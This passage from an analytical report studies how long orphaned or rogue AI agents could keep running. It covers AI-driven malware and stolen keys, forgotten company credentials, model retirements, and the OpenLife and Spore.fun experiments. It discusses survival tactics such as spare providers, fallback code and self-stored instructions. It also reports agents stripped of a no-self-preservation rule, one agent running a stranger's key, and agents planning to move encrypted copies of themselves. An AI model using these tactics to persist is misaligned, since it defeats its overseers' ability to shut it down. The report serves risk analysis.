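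CLOSEDQUORUM spreads the risk across four providers by sending requests to DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. Each model chooses the next action from a fixed menu, and the malware takes the action with the most votes. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that this means a person doesn't need to keep sending it commands. Cisco Talos researchers found only a copy with placeholder keys and could not confirm that anyone had deployed it. They think its developer meant to supply it to other criminals and add each customer's keys, according to SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote*.

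Having four providers would extend such a program's life less than it might seem. Suppose that each key lasts six months on average, that keys fail independently at a constant rate, that nobody replaces them, and that one working model is enough. With four keys at risk, the first fails after an average of 6/4 months. The second takes another 6/3 months, the third 6/2 and the last 6/1. The total is

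1.5 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12.5 months,

or about twice the life of a program with one key. If a researcher found the file and reported all four keys on the same day, most of this gain would disappear. CLOSEDQUORUM also sends its stolen data through the chat service Discord. If Discord closed that channel, the models could keep choosing actions but the operator would no longer receive the results.

Other programs use their victims' access. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* that NIK C2, a newly described malware framework, can fall back on its victims' OpenAI keys. QUIETVAULT, which Google saw in real operations in 2025, used AI tools already on the infected computer. Revoking the attackers' own keys would not stop either method. The provider would also have to revoke the victims' keys or sessions, which would interrupt legitimate work. How long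 this access lasts depends largely on how quickly victims discover the theft and replace their credentials.

Attackers can also prepare spare accounts. Google's May 2026 report describes software that pools many accounts with Gemini, Claude and OpenAI, and a script that a group linked to China had tried to use. The script allegedly registers premium accounts automatically, including the text-message check, and then cancels them. If it works as claimed, a rogue agent with similar tools might pass a phone check far more often than the 20% assumed for identity checks in the earlier estimate of how long an agent lasts. A demand for a passport or company records should be harder to meet. Google had also seen underground advertisements for fake images to get past such checks, though the advertisements don't show how often the images work.

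There is less evidence that attackers are moving to local models. An underground service called Xanthorox was advertised as a private, self-hosted AI, but in February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google disabled the Xanthorox accounts it had identified. It also said that attackers struggle to develop their own models. They can, however, download open-weight models instead.

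Google is also much more likely to notice malware that calls Gemini than malware that never contacts a provider. A search for embedded API keys would miss malware that runs only a local model. Such malware may therefore be more common than the known cases suggest.

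## Company agents left running after their owners moved on

An agent that an employee builds at work uses API keys that the company issued on purpose, so neither the provider nor the security team has an obvious reason to cancel them, whereas malware often loses its keys because somebody goes looking for them. The agent's keys stop working only if they expire or somebody revokes them. Many have no expiry date, and the figures on leaked keys suggest that it can take years for somebody to revoke them.

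### One agent and one departure

Suppose an employee in a sales department builds an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up each customer in the sales database and drafts a reply. It runs every hour on a company server. She connects it to the mailbox through her own account, to the database with a key from a service account, and to a hosted model with a key her team shares. The company pays for everything. A year later she takes a job elsewhere, and the company goes through its usual steps for departing employees.

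| Step | What it ends | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling her account | Her sign-in and usually the tokens tied to it | Keys that belong to a service account or a team |
| Resetting her password | Access that needs the old password | API keys and, at Microsoft, tokens held by a program on a server |
| Collecting her laptop | Agents that run on it | Agents on company servers or a vendor's platform |
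| Cancelling her company card | Subscriptions charged to it | Usage charged to the company's account |
| Handing over her projects | Nothing, but it can give the agent a new owner | Agents that she forgot to mention |

When the employee who set up the agent leaves, it loses access to the mailbox but keeps access to the database and the model. It may then fail at its first step every hour while still having a working key to customer records. If she had followed the usual advice for unattended work and used service accounts for all three, the agent would have kept running as before.

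Okta gives a similar example with dates, in which none of the systems malfunctions. An agent's task ends on day 10, the employee leaves on day 30, and the agent reads customer data on day 45 with a token that is valid for 90 days.

The usual steps for a departing employee miss the agent because they start from a list of the employee's accounts, and some of the agent's keys are under another name. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. Asked which identities their agents used, 43% named shared or generic service accounts and 31% named a human user's identity. Organisations could use several kinds at once.

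A list of agents and their owners would help, but few companies seem to have one. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents. Strata, an identity-management company, commissioned the survey and says it polled 285 IT and security professionals.

Many agents probably stop when their owner leaves. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports that 68.6% of the agents in its customers' systems were local agents, which run on an employee's computer and use that employee's access. Most of these should stop once the company takes back the laptop and disables the account. The agents most likely to be orphaned are those that somebody moved to a server to make them more reliable.

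### How long leaked keys keep working

The best measurements of how long forgotten credentials last come from leaks. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding and managing credentials, scans public code on GitHub for passwords, keys and other secrets that programmers have left in it. It can test whether some types still work. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that just over 64% of the secrets the company confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier.

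The set therefore lost about 9% of its surviving secrets in a year. If that rate continued, half of the survivors would still work between seven and eight years later. Secrets stop working at a faster rate soon after they leak, which suggests that owners deal with a leak fairly soon or hardly ever. GitGuardian reports that 66% of the secrets from 2023 still worked, as did 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. The 2025 secrets were only about six months old on average, and 23% of them had already stopped working.

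These percentages leave out secrets that no longer worked when GitGuardian found them, so they don't mean that 64% of everything leaked in 2022 still works. Public code on GitHub also includes hobby projects and coursework, whose authors may have less reason to replace a key than a company does. Some secrets may have stopped working because they expired or the provider cancelled them, so owners may have replaced a smaller share than the figures suggest.

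In Fishbein's test of AI keys on VirusTotal, by contrast, about 99.5% no longer worked. Part of the gap comes from the samples, since Fishbein did not start with keys already confirmed as valid. The provider probably matters too. Fishbein thinks AI companies search for and cancel their own leaked keys, and many of the services in GitGuardian's data may not.

A joint study by GitGuardian and Google suggests how much a built-in end date can matter. Every certificate has one, unlike many API keys. The companies examined a million leaked private keys, the secret halves of the key pairs that websites and other systems use to prove their identity. About 45,000 of the keys (4.5%) matched a trusted certificate. Roughly half of these had a valid certificate when they leaked, but only 2,600 certificates were still valid in September 2025, about one for every nine keys that were usable at the time of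 the leak. The comparison with the 64% figure is rough, because the leaks happened at different times and one certificate doesn't always correspond to one key.

GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails warning 600 organisations about the remaining certificates, and fewer than 10% responded. The certificates were revoked after GitGuardian contacted the certificate authorities that had issued them, which could act without waiting for the owners.

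### What companies know about their agents' keys

Baron's survey also asked how often organisations rotate their agents' credentials. Of the respondents, 20% said continuously or at every use, 17% daily or weekly, and 21% monthly or less often. Another 9% said rarely or never, and 33% did not know. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

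The 33% who did not know are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem. In the same survey, 18% of respondents said their organisation used no agents. If they also answered the rotation question, they could account for more than half of those who did not know. Others may work in a department that doesn't manage the keys. The 9% who said "rarely or never" are a clearer sign of a problem, but they number only about 20 people.

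Frequent key rotation doesn't mean that someone is looking after an agent, because software can renew an abandoned agent's keys automatically. 37% of respondents work at organisations that rotate keys at least weekly. These organisations are better protected if a key is stolen, but they could have as many abandoned agents as any other.

In Baron's survey, 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly end an agent's access if it misbehaved, and 35% were moderately confident. Another 7% said they had no clear way to revoke access at all. A company can revoke access only after somebody notices the agent, which is the step most likely to fail when the agent's owner has moved on.

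Token Security, which sells a product for finding and controlling agents, reports that 65.4% of the "agentic chatbots" in its customers' systems had never been used, though their access remained active. These chatbots are assistants, such as custom versions of ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, that an employee has connected to company data. Token Security gives no sample size or dates, so it is hard to tell how typical its customers are.

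These chatbots act only when somebody types a request, so most of them were idle rather than running unattended. The 65.4% figure therefore shows how long permissions can last without a purpose, not how long agents keep working. An idle chatbot can still cause harm, because anyone who can open it can use its permissions. Token Security found that 28.8% of agentic chatbots were open to everyone in the organisation.

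How long an unused chatbot keeps its access depends on the type of credential. A chatbot that relied on one of Microsoft's refresh tokens would lose access within about three months if nobody opened it. But Token Security reports that 51% of the external actions set up for these chatbots used hard-coded credentials, which are keys written directly into the settings. These keys can last indefinitely if nobody gave them an end date. A limit on inactivity would remove many unused chatbots and disrupt little work.

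Itamar Apelblat, Token Security's chief executive, told Help Net Security that companies treat agents more as quick experiments than as identities they need to govern. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* calls the result "Ephemeral project, permanent credential". The high share of chatbots that nobody ever used fits this pattern. Someone who builds an agent to try out an idea for an afternoon has little reason to think about when the agent's access should end.

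### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to turn conversations with visitors into sales leads. It needs access to a customer's other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records. Each customer granted this access through OAuth, a standard that lets one program access another with a token instead of a password. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held all of these tokens.

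Intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how they got into the GitHub account.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruders used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and passwords that people had written into support requests. Such a search is useful only if old credentials still work, as GitGuardian's figures suggest they often do.

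Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. It had not confirmed a theft from each one, though many later reports give 700 as the number of victims. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that, besides Salesforce tokens, the intruders had stolen valid tokens for hundreds of online services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

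Many of the companies affected by the breach were still using Drift, which could not work without a valid token. Okta is therefore only partly fair in blaming the breach on tokens that companies had issued months earlier and forgotten.

SpyCloud, a security company, is a better example of a forgotten permission. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the company as "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift, yet the Drift token could still access SpyCloud's Salesforce account. SpyCloud cut off the token only after learning of the breach. It doesn't say when it stopped being a customer, so the token may have been unnecessary for weeks or years. It is also unclear how many other former customers were in the same position.

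Requiring customers to renew Drift's access every 90 days would have protected former customers much better than current ones. SpyCloud, a former customer, would probably have let its token lapse. Customers still using Drift would have renewed theirs, and the intruders could have stolen the new tokens.

Once Salesloft knew about the problem, it quickly worked with Salesforce to revoke every active token that connected Drift to Salesforce, on 20 August. Individual customers acted later. Workday disconnected Drift on 23 August, Toast on 26 August and Avalara on 27 August, according to the unsigned list *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, which summarises companies' own statements. The 20 August revocation did not cover Drift's email connection. Google revoked those tokens after confirming on 28 August that the intruders had used them too.

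### Why the keys stay valid

Companies could set most of these credentials to expire, but somebody has to choose that option. Okta's *Threat Research* describes administrators creating long-lived API tokens to connect security tools to Microsoft's Copilot, although such tokens "can often be configured to expire". Anthropic, GitHub and Sanity also offer both expiring and permanent keys.

Some companies do set an end date for credentials and then fail to enforce it. Among GitGuardian customers who use its product to check credentials against set rules, 60.4% of the problems flagged were credentials overdue for replacement. This is a share of the problems, not of all credentials, so it doesn't show how often companies break their own rules. But late replacement was the most common failure even though these customers were paying for a tool to check for it.

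Many teams do nothing even when they know that a key has leaked, and GitGuardian thinks this is because keys are hard to replace. A key that starts in one program may end up in several code repositories, in automated build systems and with outside suppliers. Whoever replaces it has to find every copy, or something will stop working.

It is reasonable to worry about cancelling a key. In a survey of 1,000 people by 1Password, which sells password and credential management, 38% reported outages, disruptions or delays caused by credential problems such as expiry or revocation, and 34% reported credentials that had gone without rotation or stayed active longer than intended. A forgotten key usually causes no trouble until somebody steals it, but cancelling one can cause an outage that people notice immediately, and the person who cancelled it may get the blame.

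How long an agent lasts by default inside a company therefore depends much more on what people choose and enforce than on what the technology permits. This changes what the agent is likely to lose first. The earlier estimate assumed that tokens break twelve times a year, but GitGuardian's older secrets stopped working at a rate of only about 0.09 a year. If an agent's static key lasts as well as those secrets did, and its model is retired about once a year, the agent is roughly eleven times as likely to lose its model as its key in any given month.

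## Model retirements and withdrawn access

An agent with a permanent key is much more likely to lose its model than its key. The provider may retire the version the agent uses, close the interface the agent uses to reach it, or keep the model available only to some customers. Some agents stop working the day this happens, and others continue with a different model.

### What happens on the retirement date

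A program that calls a hosted model includes the model's name in every request. Some names, such as "claude-opus-4-1-20250805", contain a date and always refer to the same version. After that version's retirement date, requests that use its name fail at Anthropic and typically return a 404 ("not found") error at Google Cloud.

An orphaned agent may keep calling a retired model while its credentials remain valid. Anthropic has committed to preserving its retired models and hopes to make them available again at some point. If it brought one back under its old name, any orphaned agent still calling that name could start working again.

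An alias is a shorter name that points to one of the dated versions, and the provider decides whether to point it to a different one. OpenAI's alias "gpt-5" points to the August 2025 version, and both stop working on 11 December 2026. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether they could safely migrate by replacing the dated name for GPT-5 mini with the short one. This would not have helped, because both names point to the same version.

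Google updates its "latest" aliases to point to newer models. It switched "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, so an agent that used this name changed models twice in four months without any change to its own code. But names containing "latest" can also be shut down. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026 and its recommended replacement, "gpt-5.1-chat-latest", in July.

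A moving alias prevents the error, but the new model may behave differently, for example by omitting a field that the next program expects or by judging borderline cases another way. Levy and Berger propose running a set of representative prompts on a schedule and comparing the answers with what the agent's owner expects. This should catch many such changes, but somebody has to write the expectations and read the alerts, so it would do little for an orphaned agent.

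The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects "temperature" and two related settings for every model, not just the newest Claude models. A program that uses an older model can avoid this by requesting an earlier API version.

### How long models last

The table below covers 18 text models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put on general release between 2024 and 2026 and have since retired or scheduled for retirement. It leaves out previews, Google's models from before 2025, and variants such as Haiku, mini, nano, Lite and pro. It also leaves out Gemini 2.5 because Google has changed its plans for that generation. Where a model had several versions, the table uses the first stable one. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the release date comes from the model's name.

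| Model | Released | Ends | Days of notice | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | February 2024 | 21 July 2025 | 181 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 189 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 76 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 62 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 62 | 13 |
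| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 61 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | 14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 184 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 184 | 29 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 184 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | 21 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | 16 |
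| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 182 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 103 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 8 October 2026 (redirected) | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 8 October 2026 (redirected) | 0 | 2 |

The median time in service is about 16 months, and the median notice is about 109 days. Anthropic's eight models have a median of 13.5 months in service and 69 days of notice, compared with 21 months and 183 days for OpenAI's seven.

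An agent rarely starts on the day its model comes out. If it starts at a random point in a model's 16 months, it has eight months left on average. The 16-month median may be too low for recent models because the table includes only models with an end date. Its only 2026 models are two that Google replaced within five months. Anthropic publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model. For its newest models, that date is 9 November 2027, about a year away.

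Notice periods have varied without a steady trend. Anthropic gave 63 days' notice for its first Claude models in 2024 and about six months in two announcements in the first half of 2025. Since December 2025, it has given 60 to 62 days each time, close to the minimum it promises. OpenAI gave 92 days for GPT-4.1 and the later versions of GPT-4o, about half the six months its policy normally promises. A company that checked the schedule twice a year could have missed that entire notice period.

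Google redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor 56 days after releasing it, and its release notes contain no earlier warning. Developers had no time to test the successor before the switch, but their programs kept receiving answers. Google does not always redirect retired models, even stable ones. On 15 June 2026, it announced that three stable versions of Veo, its video model, would shut down on 30 June. Google can also postpone a shutdown. At the start of June, its deprecation table listed 24 June as the earliest shutdown date for the Imagen 4 image models, but two weeks later Google set the date at 17 August.

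### The end of the Assistants API

Closing an interface can stop an agent even if its model still works. The Assistants API let developers store an assistant on OpenAI's servers, including its instructions, tools and choice of model, and call it by an ID. OpenAI (2025) gave a year's notice that it would close the API on 26 August 2026 because the newer Responses API now had the same features. That notice period was nearly twice as long as the longest in the table.

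OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* confirms that the Assistants API closed on the planned date. *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a forum thread that began the next day, describes a company's help bot that stopped working. Someone who had since left the company had created it by hand years earlier, and nobody had kept a copy of its instructions. The company's API key still worked for other OpenAI services, and the documents the bot searched were intact, but every request for the instructions returned a 404 error.

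This bot is an example of how an agent without a maintainer can end. It outlasted the person who made it because its key did not expire and the company still had an account. It stopped on a date that OpenAI had published a year before. People at the company noticed that it was gone, so it was not fully orphaned, but nobody had been looking after it closely enough to move it in time.

Another developer in the thread had seen OpenAI's warnings but didn't know that their company used the API. Users began to complain within hours of the closure. The developer recovered the instructions from logs that their company happened to send to an outside monitoring service, and argued that OpenAI should have blocked the API a week before deleting the data. This suggestion is sensible because a short planned outage would alert owners who had missed or misunderstood the emails while they could still save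 their work.

Many people used the API through another company's product. Zapier's *Important update* warned that automations using its Assistants actions would stop on 26 August. These automations run unsupervised once set up, so a warning is easy to miss. OpenWidget, which provides chat assistants for websites, did not replace the API, so its customers could not have kept the same assistant running however well they maintained it. OpenWidget's *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) told customers that the company would switch off the feature on 25 August and that they would lose access to their chat history.

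The closure stopped any agent that depended on the interface, harmful or not. It would also have cut off SesameOp if its operators had still been using the API. There is no public count of the agents that stopped. The forum thread contains only a few reports, and developers who migrated without trouble had little reason to post there.

Even an owner who migrated in time might soon have had to migrate again. In its migration guide, OpenAI suggested turning each assistant into a "prompt", a different kind of object stored on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI will close that feature too, on 30 November 2026, and the guide now includes a warning about the closure. An owner who switched to prompts on the last possible day would have had 96 days before the next deadline.

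### GPT-5.5 and the difference between a subscription and a key

A provider can also withdraw a model from some of its products and leave it in others. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that from 14 October 2026 people who signed in with a subscription would lose GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex. Developers who paid for the API could keep using it. In mid-November, OpenAI's schedule still had no API shutdown date for the model.

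OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so subscribers were due to have it for less than six months. According to Elbalad News' *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026), ordinary chats would move to a new default model automatically, but people who used Codex through a subscription had to manually update saved settings, custom agents, scheduled tasks and scripts that named GPT-5.5.

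Suppose a developer has scheduled Codex to check her company's code every night with GPT-5.5. If the task signs in through her subscription and she doesn't update it, it could start failing on 14 October. The same task with an API key would keep running. The subscription may well be cheaper, but she would have to update the task sooner.

OpenAI has split access in this way several times. The dates for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, The Decoder (2026) and the two reports on GPT-5.5.

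| Model | Leaves ChatGPT | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026 | 14 July 2025 |
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | 23 October 2026 for the first version, 14 January 2027 for later ones |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 October 2026 | No date announced |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and o3 stay available in the API for between three and a half months and nearly 13 months after they leave ChatGPT. GPT-4.5 left the API first, perhaps because it was only ever a preview there. In some cases, ChatGPT subscribers also got less warning than API users. The Decoder reports that subscribers got 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

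Removing GPT-5.5 would have little effect on a rogue agent. If the agent had taken over somebody's subscription, it could switch to another model in the same account, because OpenAI was withdrawing one model, not access to the account. The removal would most affect subscribers who had forgotten about their scheduled tasks or didn't know how to change them.

### Gemini 2.5 and the limit on new users

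In June 2026, Google listed 16 October as the earliest date it might shut down Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. On 18 September it announced that the models were not deprecated after all and that it would keep serving them until further notice, but only to people who had actively used them. Google explained that it wanted enough capacity for both existing workflows and new applications.

This policy protects an orphaned agent because its account has already used the model and keeps access for as long as Google serves the model, without anyone having to act. A rogue agent that lost its account and opened a new one could not use Gemini 2.5, and neither could a copied agent that needed its own account. This is a small obstacle, since new accounts can use Google's newer models, but it could matter to an agent whose program names only the old one.

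Some legitimate developers ran into the same limit. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a developer reports that requests from a new project failed even though Google's documentation still listed the model as available until October. A company that moves a working system into a new project, for example after a merger or to separate its bills, could break the system this way without changing any code.

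Availability also depends on where a customer buys access. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* reports that the model had no shutdown date on Google's developer API but a retirement date of 20 October 2026 on its business platform. Anthropic likewise warns that Amazon Bedrock and the Claude service managed by Google set their own retirement schedules. An agent that loses a model on one platform may therefore still find it on another if it has an account there.

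A provider can also cut off a model by mistake. Before its listed shutdown date, Gemini 2.5 Flash began returning an error message that the model was no longer available and that developers should update their code. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, several users reported soon afterwards that it worked again, and one suspected that Google had disabled the wrong model. The simplest unattended agent would have kept retrying and recovered when the model came back. A more capable agent might have acted on the message and switched to a worse model unnecessarily.

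### Whether an agent could repair the break

An agent can switch to a successor before the retirement date, while its old model still works and it can test the result. Developers can already ask OpenAI's Codex to migrate a project to the recommended replacement. A successful rewrite is evidently not enough by itself, since OpenAI also tells developers to run representative requests on both models and compare the output, speed and cost before switching real traffic.

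Once an agent's only model stops responding, the agent can't reason about what went wrong. The surrounding program still runs, but it can only follow rules written in advance. A simple rule may be enough, such as trying a second model after an error, or fetching the provider's current list of models and using the first one that responds. As with automatic token renewal, the agent's survival may depend on whether a developer wrote those few lines of code.

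Spare models help an agent less if they all come from one provider. Providers often retire older models in batches, so the spares tend to disappear at about the same time. Suppose a developer set up an agent on 1 September 2025 to use GPT-5, with o3, GPT-4.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as spares. OpenAI retires GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026 and the other two on 14 January 2027, so the three spares together extend the agent's life by only 34 days.

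Spare models from other companies are less likely to fail at the same time as the main model, but they aren't fully reliable either. If the developer had added Claude Sonnet 4, access to it would have ended in June 2026, before any of the OpenAI models. Gemini 2.5 Pro would still be available, but only to users who had actively used it before. If the agent had never called it, Google might refuse the request when the agent needed the spare.

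Switching to the model a provider recommends also keeps an agent running for only a limited time. When OpenAI shut down the first version of GPT-4 in March 2026, it recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1, and both will be gone within ten months of that shutdown. The recommendation can also change before the deadline. OpenAI first suggested GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5, but had changed this to GPT-5.6 Sol by August 2026 and to GPT-6.1 Sol by November. An agent would do better to check the current list each time than to store one recommendation.

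An agent also needs accurate information about the change. The owner of the lost help bot reported that, after the closure, OpenAI's own documentation assistant wrongly said existing assistants could still be retrieved and suggested converting them into prompts. The owner spent time finding out that neither worked. This is one person's report, but the problem is probably common. A model learns about interfaces from text written before its training ended, so it has to look up later changes, and the documents it finds may also be out of date.

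Even a capable agent with a spare model cannot recover data stored only on servers it can no longer access. The help bot's instructions existed only on OpenAI's servers, as did the conversations of anyone who had not saved them elsewhere. An agent that keeps its instructions and records on its own machine avoids this risk, and a rogue agent that planned for its own survival would have an obvious reason to do so.

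In the earlier estimate, an agent had a 90% chance of surviving each model retirement, but these cases suggest that few agents are close to that figure. An agent whose program names one fixed version and has no fallback will stop at the first retirement, unless its provider redirects the request. An agent that checks for available models and adjusts its requests could get through many retirements, as long as its account stays open and somebody pays the bill. OpenAI sometimes sells large customers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but they have to arrange this with its sales staff, so it is of little use to an agent on its own.

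An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't face a retirement date, but it still needs a machine that can run the model. If a hosting company stops offering the model, the agent can look for another host, which is much less likely to change the agent's behaviour than switching to a different model.

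## OpenLife and Spore.fun: agents meant to keep themselves running

OpenLife and Spore.fun are experiments with agents whose main aim is to stay running, unlike the company agents and Twitter bots described so far, which weren't designed to pay their own bills or replace a lost account. In OpenLife, agents had a limited amount of money and had to earn more before it ran out. In Spore.fun, agents held their own cryptocurrency and could create new agents if they attracted enough investment. People repaired both systems during the experiments, so neither measures how long an agent lasts alone, but both are useful evidence about which needs such agents struggle to meet.

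### Six agents on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce features of living things in software and machines. It tested whether agents on the open internet could maintain themselves as living things do. The researchers deployed six agents: two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4, and one used Gemma 4, an open-weight model that ran locally. The published account covers about twelve weeks, to mid-June 2026, and the experiment continued after that.

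Each agent ran on a schedule, read notes it had written to itself and chose what to do next. The agents wrote essays, composed music, built websites and talked to each other on Discord. Each agent started with a balance of $600, which every model call reduced. The researchers treated an empty balance as death.

No agent earned enough to keep going before its money ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. They don't make clear whether the $600 and the $15 were for each agent or for the whole group.

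No agent earned money by itself until after this change. Around day 79, an agent named sami collected 20 of its essays into a short book and put it on sale. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, and sami noticed about a day later. The sale paid for eight hours of sami's operation if each agent received $15 a day, or two days if the six agents shared that amount.

An agent's savings last longer if the gap between its spending and its income is small. An agent that has a balance of B dollars, spends c dollars a day and earns r dollars a day will last

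B / (c − r) days,

as long as it spends more than it earns. With no income, $600 lasts 40 days at $15 a day. To last 16 months, the median time that the hosted models in the earlier table stayed in service, the same agent would need to earn nearly $14 a day, or about 92% of its costs.

Spending less extends how long an agent can run as much as earning more does. Early in the run, an agent woke every five minutes, including dozens of times overnight. Each waking cost a few cents, which added up to most of its daily budget until the researchers lengthened the interval. An agent that woke once a day for five cents could make $600 last more than 30 years if it had no other costs. It would achieve very little, and the provider would retire its hosted model long before the money ran out.

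### Why the agents could not support themselves

Masumori and colleagues attribute the agents' lack of income to software that was not yet good enough for long stretches of self-directed work and to an internet that offers agents almost no way to earn money. The researchers improved the software during the run, and the agents' activity became steadier, but the agents still earned almost nothing.

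Phone verification and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to tell people from programs, also kept the agents from signing up for websites by themselves. Unstable authentication sometimes cut them off from services they already used.

These problems affect an agent at different times. It faces a sign-up check when it starts and whenever it replaces a lost account. Authentication can fail at any time. If signing in again works, the agent loses a few minutes, but if it needs a new account, it must pass the sign-up check again. Lack of income causes no trouble at first, but when the money runs out, everything that costs money stops on the same day.

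It is hard to tell how much account problems contributed to the poor income. An agent can't take payment without a seller's account, however good its work is. The researchers report that services blocked some of the agents' attempts to make money and that authentication failures increased as budgets fell. But demand was also weak. The agents' mass posting drew little response, and someone dismissed it as "slop". Better access to accounts would probably not have been enough to fix the poor income.

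The researchers also found that a model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding the problems it needs to solve to survive. This weakness may be easier for developers to fix than failed identity checks, because a more capable model might find better work but still wouldn't have a legal identity.

### How much help the agents had

People created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and added tools that the agents requested. A seventh agent, kei, applied changes to the code under human supervision. The $15 a day was only part of the support. Without that support, the agents would have stopped when their money ran out, and some might have stopped earlier because of a failed login.

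The run was also too short to test many of the expiry dates covered earlier. It lasted twelve weeks, and some tokens expire after 90 days, so an agent that survived the whole run might still have lost its access a week later. Hosted models usually stay available for far longer than twelve weeks.

OpenLife also doesn't test whether ordinary agents try to preserve themselves, because the researchers changed the agents' instructions. OpenClaw, the open-source software they built on, includes a default instruction that agents should "not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". The researchers removed this instruction in late April. They also stopped describing the agents as personal assistants and told them that they were artificial life, living in the real world.

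The agents then started many more activities unprompted. Masumori and colleagues think the new instructions probably caused much of this increase, but they made other changes during the run and can't separate the effects. The extra activity did not bring in enough money to keep the agents running, and it probably used up their savings faster. When the basic income began to limit spending, total activity fell.

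The researchers saw no agent try to seize resources or get around its containment. This is weak evidence about rogue agents, since people controlled the budget, watched what the agents did and could stop any of them. It does mean the $5 came from an agent trying to earn money honestly, while a rogue agent might steal.

An agent named liv ran a command with an API key that a stranger had emailed to it, without first finding out who the sender was. This caused no serious harm, but an agent that is short of access could extend its life by taking credentials from strangers and lose control of itself in the process. The agents later began to record how far they trusted each contact. They also designed a scheme for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the others agreed that its host had failed, though somebody would still have had to pay for a machine to run the copy.

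### Births and deaths in Spore.fun

Part of the OpenLife team had already tried a design that avoids ordinary accounts. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024), in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, describe a program that ran on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. They tested it on an Ethereum test network in 2022 and reported that it worked well. But test-network coins have no market value, so the trial could not show whether the program would earn enough to keep running.

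Spore.fun used real money. The team behind Phala Network, which rents out computing power for cryptocurrency, launched it on 25 December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) covers the next four months. Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced payments on the blockchain and interviewed two of the developers.

Each Spore.fun agent issued its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on how much attention it gets. The agent paid for its computing with money from the coin. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was to destroy itself and pass any remaining money to a shared fund.

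The last column of this table divides each generation's offspring by the number of agents in it.

| Generation | Agents | Offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

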